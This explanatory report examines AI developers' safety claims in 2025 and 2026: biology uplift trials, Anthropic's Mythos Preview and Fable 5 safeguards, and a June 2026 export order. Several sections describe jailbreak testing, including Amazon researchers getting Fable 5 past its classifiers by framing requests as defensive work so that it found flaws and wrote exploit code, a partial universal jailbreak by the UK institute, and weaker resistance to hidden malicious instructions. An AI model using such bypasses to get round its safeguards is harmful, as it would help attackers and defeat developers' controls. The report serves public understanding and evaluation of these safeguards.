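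Patching is the right response to a discovered attack, but seven discoveries in four rounds suggest that there were more to find. OpenAI acknowledged that unknown universal jailbreaks might surface after the launch. In the same document, it said that with the safeguards in place users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had considered. The two statements fit badly together, and the first is more believable.

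OpenAI also gave people without biology training two one-hour quizzes on known biological agents, one taken with ordinary web resources and one with ChatGPT Agent. Average scores were higher with ChatGPT Agent on one subject (50.5% versus 44.7%) and slightly lower on the other (36.9% versus 37.8%). The study was large enough to rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Because participants used the product with its safeguards in place, the lack of a large benefit could mean that the model knew too little or that the safeguards worked.

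### Do novices with AI do better in a laboratory?

Quizzes and written plans don't test the manual skill that biology demands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest trial that includes it. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

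Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. On the individual tasks, the AI group usually did a little better and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

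Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. It also supplied the materials, so it did not test obstacles such as the screening of DNA orders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly funded the trial. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the result does not make their products look good.

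Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence about the ASL-3 protections, because only 11% of participants used Opus 4, the first model to have them. The difference between the computer-based and laboratory results helps explain why a September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, calls the laboratory evidence mixed.

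*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used participants' notebooks and conversations to trace many failures in the Active Site trial to unworkable designs, where many readers had blamed poor manual skill. The original scoring implied that 56 people in the AI group had solved a design step at the computer and that only 12 of them then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a design that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41%, not 21%. The models had often given wrong advice, and the article reports that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that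 has a stake in the subject because it advised Anthropic and OpenAI on these threats, though the notebook counts are more than opinion.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 could guide a novice through laboratory work. The trial would count heavily against a claim that Opus 4 could do this, but it counts much less against what Anthropic said, because even a trial with 153 people over eight weeks could not rule out a doubling. The reanalysis suggests that the precaution was more early than mistaken.

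Neither company could have waited for the trial's results. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors explains that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers launched four new leading models while it ran. The essay proposes running trials regularly, perhaps twice a year, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. This approach works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded a model.

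A company that requires evidence of danger before adding protections can read similar evidence as reassurance. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection tested whether its model Beam gave a novice more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in writing a plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, which means it cannot establish the report's conclusion that neither model "offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". Under the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, such an uncertain result would be a reason to add protections.

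### The commitment Anthropic dropped in 2026

In 2025, Anthropic's scaling policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable. So if Anthropic could not show that a model was safe without ASL-3 safeguards, and could not make those safeguards work, it would have had to stop.

Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, replaced that promise with regular risk reports, on the grounds that the overall risk depends on several companies. If the most careful developer stops and the rest continue, the danger remains and that developer has less influence over it.

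The obvious objection is that competition was foreseeable. A promise to stop matters most when rivals are continuing, because that is when a company has the most to lose by stopping, and withdrawing the promise under pressure gives people reason to discount the next one. A company can also explain in a report why it released a model without giving anyone the power to reverse the decision, so more disclosure does not replace a commitment to stop.

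In Anthropic's defence, the old promise was less strict than it sounded. The company had already said in May 2025 that it could not quantify the risk from biological misuse, so whether that risk was "acceptable" had always been its own judgement. Anthropic is more open about this in the new version. But the change also weakens the argument that made the 2025 releases consistent, that the developer would withhold a dangerous model if the safeguards fell short. After loosening the promise, Anthropic did continue to sell its strongest models behind classifiers.

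### Is "we cannot rule it out" a warning?

Taken literally, the statement that danger could not be ruled out describes the limits of a test, so a year without an attack does not make it a false alarm. It also carries little information about the model. Suppose 100 models come close to the threshold and 10 of them are dangerous. If the tests can clear only 30 of the 90 harmless ones, the developer must treat the other 70 models as dangerous, and it will be right about one in seven of them. With better tests that clear 80 of the 90, it would treat 20 as dangerous and be right about half of them. The rule would be working properly in both cases, but the public would learn much from the label only in the second.

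The public mostly heard a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. Fortune (2025) reported that the "High" rating meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, though OpenAI had said it had no definitive evidence of this. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented a precaution as a warning, though the article's opening sentence said only that the model "might" raise the risk. Headlines about GPT-2 had also dropped the hedge. This time OpenAI had made the mistake easier, because a reader who sees a product rated "High" for biological capability will naturally assume that somebody measured it and found it high.

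Specialists understood the rating as a precaution. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. The safeguards also risked annoying the companies' customers. On hard test cases, about a third of what OpenAI's main monitor flagged as dangerous was not. A company that privately thought the risk was nonsense would have little reason to impose such false alarms on its customers.

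A single such statement should therefore do little damage to a company's credibility, but the damage can grow with repetition. In August 2025 OpenAI used almost the same sentence about GPT-5, its next flagship model. If companies say this about every new model, listeners will stop treating it as news, even when the evidence has become stronger. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model did not need them. Publishing the results of such tests, including those that show a precaution was unnecessary, would let outsiders see how often the doubt had been justified.

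## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026: from restricted sale to general sale

Anthropic said it could not rule out a danger when it put Claude Opus 4 on sale in 2025, and in April 2026 it said it had seen one. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than "all but the most skilled humans", and supplied it only to organisations that would use it for defence. On June 9 it put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5, with new safeguards.

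### The April warning and its terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that the developers had since fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The third was a chain of several flaws in Linux that let someone with an ordinary user account take complete control of the machine.

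For many of the remaining flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details. When the company publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the details match what Anthropic had in April, although a match does not show that a flaw is serious.

The warning was mostly about other developers. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people with no interest in using them safely, and wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Project Glasswing was its attempt to give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. It promised them up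 to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one).

The credits are weaker evidence of sincerity than the same sum in cash would be, because free use of a product costs the seller less than its list price and is a common way to win customers. Anthropic donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

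Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, said the company had called the model too dangerous to release to the general public. Anthropic's announcement was less blunt. The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but its "eventual goal" was to let all its users work with models of that class once it had safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It would test these first on a less risky Opus model. The April announcement therefore already contained the plan for a general release, but it gave neither a date nor a measurable standard for the safeguards, so outsiders could not have said what result would end the restriction, as with GPT-2.

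### Independent tests of the capability

The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of exercise. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

The harder exercise was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Getting from first reconnaissance to full control takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $12,500 at the Glasswing price, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached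 that limit.

The institute's simulated network had no human defenders or defensive software, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the exercise began after the attacker had gained access. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment.

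The AI Security Institute later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a statement from Logan Graham, who leads Glasswing at Anthropic, that the company had shipped this version to partners at the launch. If so, the institute's first results understated the capabilities of the model that partners already had.

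Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supplied evidence from real software. It had earlier used Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security flaws. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 more, all of which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla does not report how much computing or staff time went into each search, so this was not a controlled comparison. But Mythos Preview probably had the harder job, because Mozilla had already fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 and many human experts had found. Mozilla judged the model as capable as the best human security researchers, and said it had seen no flaw that an elite researcher could not have found.

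These results are fairly strong evidence for Anthropic's claim about finding flaws. They are weaker evidence for the prediction of severe fallout, because a flaw in a browser is not yet a working attack, and the institute's simulated companies were not defending themselves.

### The case for and against the restriction

Others shared Gary Marcus's scepticism. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, collected objections from people who had looked at the technical details. Philo Groves observed that the model's much-publicised attack on Firefox worked only with certain security features turned off and built on flaws Opus had already discovered. The chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported that small, cheap, openly available models had "recovered much of the same analysis" when given the flaws Anthropic had highlighted.

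Groves's objection to that demonstration is a good one, since few people browse with the protections off. The Hugging Face result is harder to interpret. Mythos adds little risk if cheap models can do the same work, but recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole program. If a program has 10,000 sections and one contains a serious flaw, a cheap model that spots the flaw but also raises false alarms on 5% of the sound sections gives an engineer about 500 false leads to check. A better model with a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives about 10. Both models would get the same score on a test that uses only the flawed section.

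The security writer Davi Ottenheimer also raises the problem of false alarms in *Mythos Grading Mythos*. He points out that the tens of thousands of items in a later Glasswing report are findings of the kind any scanning tool produces, not confirmed bugs, and he asks where the patches are. Patches are the right thing to count for a project meant to give defenders a head start. Mozilla's 271 bugs are more convincing than the larger totals because Mozilla fixed them.

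Others thought the restriction was right. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for the security company Corridor, told Platformer that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected openly downloadable models to catch up at finding bugs within about six months, after which every ransomware gang could use them without leaving traces for the police. Cisco's security chief also said a threshold had been crossed, but Cisco was a Glasswing partner and made the statement for the announcement.

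How much a head start of a few months helps depends on how many flaws there are. Stamos described an optimistic case, in which the model is one step beyond human ability and there are many flaws but a finite number, and a pessimistic one, in which each new model uncovers kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. Defenders who search early can fix a large share of the flaws before attackers find them in the optimistic case, but have to start again with every release in the pessimistic one. Mozilla firmly takes the optimistic view. It argues that engineers design software like Firefox so that people can understand it, which limits how strange its flaws can be, though it concedes that this could change if AI writes more of the code.

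Restricting the model also gave Anthropic great power. The journalist Kelsey Piper remarked that a private company now had the means to break into almost every well-known piece of software, and Platformer added that the model had become much more attractive to steal. Anthropic alone chose who would get it, and the White House soon wanted a say. Fortune (2026) reported in April that President Trump's chief of staff was due to meet Dario Amodei. *The Mythos Boomerang* (2026), a newsletter article that cites the Wall Street Journal, says the White House stopped Anthropic from expanding the programme from about 50 organisations to about 120. On June 2 Anthropic announced 150 new organisations. *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that this expansion helped lead to the export order that took Fable 5 off the market ten days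 later.

### How Anthropic prepared the model for general sale

On June 9, Anthropic launched two products built on the same model. It sold Fable 5 to the public at 40% of the Mythos Preview rates, charging $10 for every million tokens of input and $50 for every million of output. It offered Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards removed, to the Glasswing partners at the same price as Fable 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and said it had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

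When a user sends Fable 5 a request, separate classifiers check whether it concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). They also check for jailbreak attempts. If they flag the request, Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, instead of having Fable 5 answer it, and tells the user.

This fallback makes a false alarm less annoying than a refusal. It also limits marginal risk, because an attacker whom the classifiers catch gets only the help that an existing product already gave. If the classifiers worked perfectly, selling Fable 5 would add little danger in the areas they cover. The added danger comes from requests they miss and from requests that look harmless but are part of a harmful project.

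In Anthropic's early data, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all customers, most of whom rarely ask about viruses or network intrusion. Biologists were affected much more, since Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. Anthropic was "no longer certain" that its earlier, narrower block was enough. It feared that well-resourced groups would use the model for highly risky research, and it had seen its models get better at practical science.

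One of its examples came from gene therapy, where researchers use small viruses to carry genes into cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. The answers came from unpublished experiments, so the models could not have read them. Anthropic's new models, which were not trained for this task, beat specialised protein models. Shell assembly is the simplest trait of the virus to predict, and someone designing a dangerous virus would have to get much more right. The argument for the broad block is therefore the one Anthropic made for Opus 4, that it could not rule out the danger.

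The block had a commercial cost. Anthropic said in the same announcement that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of the company's own drug-design work about tenfold, and that 9 of 14 protein targets had yielded strong drug candidates. A drug company that bought Fable 5 could not use most of that ability. A company interested only in sales is unlikely to have designed its product this way. The motive for the distillation classifier is less clear. Anthropic says it is concerned that developers in authoritarian countries could copy the model and release it without safeguards, but the classifier also protects Anthropic from competitors.

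Customers with a checked identity and purpose could get past some of these restrictions:

| Version | Users | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | On | On |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Lifted | On |
| Biology access (planned in June) | A small number of researchers | On | Lifted |

A security firm thus gets no extra help with viruses, and a biologist gets none with hacking.

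The 30-day retention rule covers all of these versions, even when customers use the model through another company's cloud service. Anthropic says it will not train on the stored conversations, will log every time an employee views them, and will delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. It keeps them partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests.

### The evidence for the safeguards

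Anthropic reported several tests before the launch, and each has a limit that it mostly acknowledged.

The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody tried to evade them in that test. Anthropic had also set the system to block flagged requests outright, whereas a customer would get an answer from Opus 4.8. An outside partner then sent harmful requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Because real attackers do not stop after one message, Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short task and could go back and try again whenever the system blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier models. The tasks were mostly simple, and some only required encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak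 on more complex and realistic tasks.

The best-known result is that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, for a reward, and did not find one. How reassuring this is depends on how long such a search normally takes. Suppose that skilled people find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every T hours. The chance that 1,000 hours produce none is then

e^(−1000/T)

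For T = 100 the chance is less than one in 20,000, so the test nearly rules out a weakness this easy to find. The chance is about 5% for T = 333 and about 37% for T = 1,000. The bounty is therefore good evidence that a universal jailbreak takes more than about 330 hours of skilled work on average, but it can't rule out one that takes 1,000. Ten people working full time would reach 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks. The assumption of a steady rate is crude, and bounty testers may try harder or less hard than criminals who expect to make money.

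The UK AI Security Institute's results were less reassuring. Anthropic disclosed that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak "within a brief initial testing window", and launched the model anyway. The decision to launch is defensible for a company that aims to catch universal jailbreaks early because it probably cannot prevent them all. But that approach depends heavily on how fast Anthropic can detect and close one, which none of the tests above measured. Speed is especially important in cybersecurity, because an attacker who has extracted a working exploit no longer needs the model.

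In its June announcement, Anthropic also restated the April condition in stronger terms. It said it had hoped to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse", and that the safeguards were now robust enough. The company made that judgment by itself, as it and OpenAI had in 2025.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 had become worse than its predecessors in some respects, including resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Anthropic had reported these declines, but gave them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis called this the clearest sign that the company had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regarded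 the problem as common to the leading developers. Such weaknesses matter for credibility, even though they do not make it easier for a customer to build a weapon, because the public depends on the developer's own summary for almost everything it knows about the safeguards.

On October 6, Anthropic loosened its restrictions for security professionals by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, through which they can apply for models with fewer blocks. The programme now has three levels, all of which include Anthropic's most capable models, among them Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's members moved to the Specialized Access level. The scheme began with about 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic, but any qualifying security team can now apply. The change covers only cybersecurity, so it does not help biologists.

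### What the delay cost Anthropic

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for people who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing, because the company withheld a model as too dangerous in April and publicly released a version of it two months later. The sequence alone does not show that the warning was insincere, since the April announcement had made better safeguards the condition for release, and the June product had them. But two months is a short time for a company that had also written that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years". Anthropic was relying on the safeguards to keep the new abilities from attackers while defenders continued that work.

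Amodei answered the charge of marketing in Bloomberg's documentary *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), which came out the day after Fable 5. He said that "we have suffered enormously commercially from not releasing this model". If that is true, the restriction was a costly signal, the kind that makes a warning believable.

Restricting Mythos was probably a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but a smaller one than it would have been for most companies. Amodei said in the film that it is very hard to hold back a model "if you're not the leading player", and that Anthropic could be more cautious because it was ahead. It also used Mythos to speed up its own research during those months, an advantage its customers did not have. Its computing capacity was also already strained. In Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the longer version of the interview,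 he said that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, far more than the company had planned for. Even in June, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, and said it would restore it when capacity allowed. A company that cannot serve every customer gives up less by turning some away. These factors make the sacrifice hard to measure from outside, but they do not show that Anthropic restricted Mythos because it lacked capacity.

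### What Anthropic asked of government

Anthropic published its policy proposals on June 10, one day after the launch, and Amodei explained why it was asking for more than before. In 2023 and 2024 the company could foresee dangerous models but not the exact form of the danger. It feared that early laws would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, so it supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices. He argued that Mythos Preview had changed this by proving "beyond doubt" that AI models were tools of national strategic importance. He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon.

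Axios reported that Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further by making tests mandatory. His warning about Mythos was also his main evidence for regulation. That is reasonable if the evidence is good, but anyone who doubts the warning has a reason to distrust the proposals too.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework gives the details. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer is also large enough, and four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. A covered developer would have to:

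- publish a safety framework and follow it, with a named executive responsible;
- publish test results and known limits when it releases a clearly more capable model, or a similar one with much weaker safeguards;
- assess the overall risk of its models at least every six months, in enough detail for an outsider to reach a similar conclusion;
- report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

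An independent evaluator would review the six-monthly risk report and publish any disagreements. To stop developers from picking lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

The developer therefore has to produce evidence of safety, but the proposal is less clear about when. Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests approval before sale, and in the Bloomberg film he called for "required pre-release testing". Under the framework, however, the evaluator periodically reviews the developer's latest risk report, and the recommended provisions don't require the developer to delay a new model's release until that review. A developer could release a model several months before receiving the independent assessment.

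The proposal would let the agency respond to a violation by fining the developer or forbidding it to release further models until it has corrected the problem. The agency could also restrict a model already in use, but only "in extreme cases".

Fable 5 would probably still have gone on sale if the framework had been law on June 9, with the optional rule that the agency may not act on its own view of the risk. The agency could have acted only if Anthropic's assessment or an evaluator's had found a significant risk of catastrophe with the safeguards working, or if the paperwork or the evaluation had been deficient. Anthropic had published a system card and hired outside testers, and its own assessment was favourable. The British institute's partial jailbreak would not by itself have counted as a violation. An official who distrusted the safeguards would have needed an evaluator to agree.

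This restraint is deliberate, because Amodei wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The framework would forbid the agency to treat developers differently for reasons unrelated to their models' risks and test records. This was a practical concern for Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Parts of the proposal are strict on developers, including Anthropic. It would ban misleading statements about compliance, scale fines with a company's worldwide revenue, and protect employees who report dangers. Obeying the federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

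### The "gun license" remark

In the week after the launch, a claim spread that Amodei had compared Mythos to a weapon that should require a gun licence. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, traced the claim to a post on X by the betting site Polymarket but could not verify it or establish where he had supposedly said it.

About 33 minutes into Bloomberg's documentary of June 10, Amodei describes his surprise at how much the model had improved at finding flaws. He then recalls that "some of the early companies that we gave this to" called it "a super weapon", told Anthropic that "you should have to own a gun license to use it", and asked Anthropic not to release it.

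Amodei did make the remark, but he was repeating what unnamed customers had said. He was also talking about Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted in April, not Fable 5 with its safeguards. Anthropic was already vetting every Mythos user before granting access, which resembles a gun licence. Its proposals to the government would put duties on the companies that build powerful models, but would not require customers to pass vetting or hold a licence.

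He still chose to repeat the line in a film about his company. Quoting a frightened customer lets a seller convey its product's power without having to defend the comparison. The film includes part of the quotation in its opening minute but omits the sentence about the licence.

In the April announcement and the June launch text, Anthropic used the language of dual use, describing Mythos's abilities as dangerous in the wrong hands and "invaluable" for finding and fixing flaws. It did not call Mythos a weapon. In his essay, Amodei calls AI models "tools" of strategic consequence and reserves the comparison with nuclear material for possible later systems. He was less restrained on June 10, when he told Good Morning America that if China had built Mythos, "they would have used it to attack us". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarised the essay as a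 picture of AI as a strategic weapon in the hands of states. That goes beyond his wording, but someone who had heard all his statements that week could fairly have formed the same impression.

### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI sold its cyber-capable models that year at three levels of access, from the ordinary GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic similarly sells one model to the public as Fable 5 and to vetted customers as Mythos 5. The main difference is that Anthropic first withheld its model from the public for two months and said much more about the danger.

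Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis of that year's statements, posts and articles from Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. Five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic or Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI or Sam Altman. Critics accused Anthropic of helping to bring the June export order on itself.

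The count measures how often each company spoke of risk, not how accurately it described its models. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the models. The research group Epoch AI combined scores from several cybersecurity tests and compared them with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some people had found the two models about equally good. Epoch suggests one reason is that there was an early version of Mythos Preview as well as the much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners.

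On these figures, Anthropic had grounds for a louder warning in April, but hardly for one eight times as loud. If GPT-5.5 was only four or five months behind Mythos Preview, and OpenAI was already selling it with its own safeguards, then a jailbroken competitor could already do part of what a jailbroken Fable 5 could do. That makes Anthropic's June release easier to defend, because it would have added less risk, but it also makes Anthropic's warning less distinctive.

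The Bloomberg film quotes Altman as saying that, despite his differences with Anthropic, "I mostly trust them as a company". Amodei says in the same film that he left OpenAI because he could not trust the people running it.

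## The export order of June 2026: who had to prove what after the safeguard was bypassed

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic shut both models down worldwide that night, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. The government had published no evidence that the bypass was dangerous, and Anthropic had not yet shown that it was harmless, so much depended on which of them had to prove its case.

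### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers found a way of requesting defensive work that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Accounts differ on how this reached the government. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the possibility of a jailbreak with officials on June 11. Sources told the Financial Times that Jassy spoke to officials on June 12 about the capabilities of leading models in general. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi, collects these versions and adds an anonymous source's claim that the White House had asked Amazon to test the model.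 Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on a Friday. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

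Lutnick apparently intended this. People familiar with a call that evening told the Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes, that when Amodei said the order meant the company couldn't have the model out, Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners. Britain's prime minister reportedly asked for an exemption for British users, but an American official called exempting even an ally "completely illogical".

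### David Sacks's argument

The government did not publicly explain the order. The fullest account of its reasons came a day later in a post by David Sacks, the White House's former AI "czar", who now co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Sacks was passing on what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, both summarise the post. Its argument has four steps:

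1. Anthropic promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and lobbied for the government to regulate it as one.
2. Fable 5 is Mythos with guardrails.
3. A hole in the guardrails therefore lets people operate a cyberweapon, which is serious whatever the size of the hole.
4. Anthropic had to fix the hole or take the model down. It refused, so the government acted.

The claim about promotion is exaggerated but has some basis. Anthropic's launch announcements did not call Mythos a weapon, but Amodei had repeated a customer's "super weapon" remark on film and wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Others shared Sacks's impression. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus on Anthropic's publicity: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." This fairly describes the company's image, but Lutnick did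 not cite its publicity as grounds for the order.

Sacks was right that the two products share one underlying model, so a universal jailbreak would give anyone with access to Fable 5 the abilities Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders.

Not every bypass reaches those abilities. Fable 5's classifiers had such a wide safety margin that an attacker could get past them and still obtain only what any other model would provide. Zvi thought the order absurd, but he gives a good version of the opposing worry when he says that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the problem is that it got out.

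He also proposed an experiment to settle the matter. Testers would take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the weaker models. If Fable 5 helped more than the weaker models did, Sacks would be right about the danger.

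The demand to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model would be reasonable for a universal jailbreak, but it would remove most of the industry's products from the market if it applied to every vulnerability. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June.

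Officials could also have used the institute's partial jailbreak of Fable 5 as evidence against Anthropic. According to CNAS, the institute developed the jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The jailbreak was better evidence that the safeguards might fail broadly than anything publicly known about Amazon's report.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, and that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It said that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

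Fable 5 came back, so "halt" is a strong word, but a rule of this kind could still keep a model off the market for much of its life. If researchers found one narrow jailbreak a month and each took 18 days to settle, about as long as this one did, customers would be without the model 60% of the time.

The appeal to other models can be reconciled with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any of them. Both can hold if the bypass reached only abilities that other models share, and not the ones that make Mythos 5 unusual.

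Anthropic later tested this and reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of the flaws, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

These results are strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what the technique might do elsewhere, because the researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. Fable 5's success on a flaw that every model can find is little evidence of whether the technique would work on a flaw that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison does not include the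 harder test that Zvi described.

There were other reasons to doubt that it would have passed that test. Mythos stood out because it could find several flaws by itself and chain them into a complete attack. Amazon's researchers had to do part of the work by hand.

### Who had read the report

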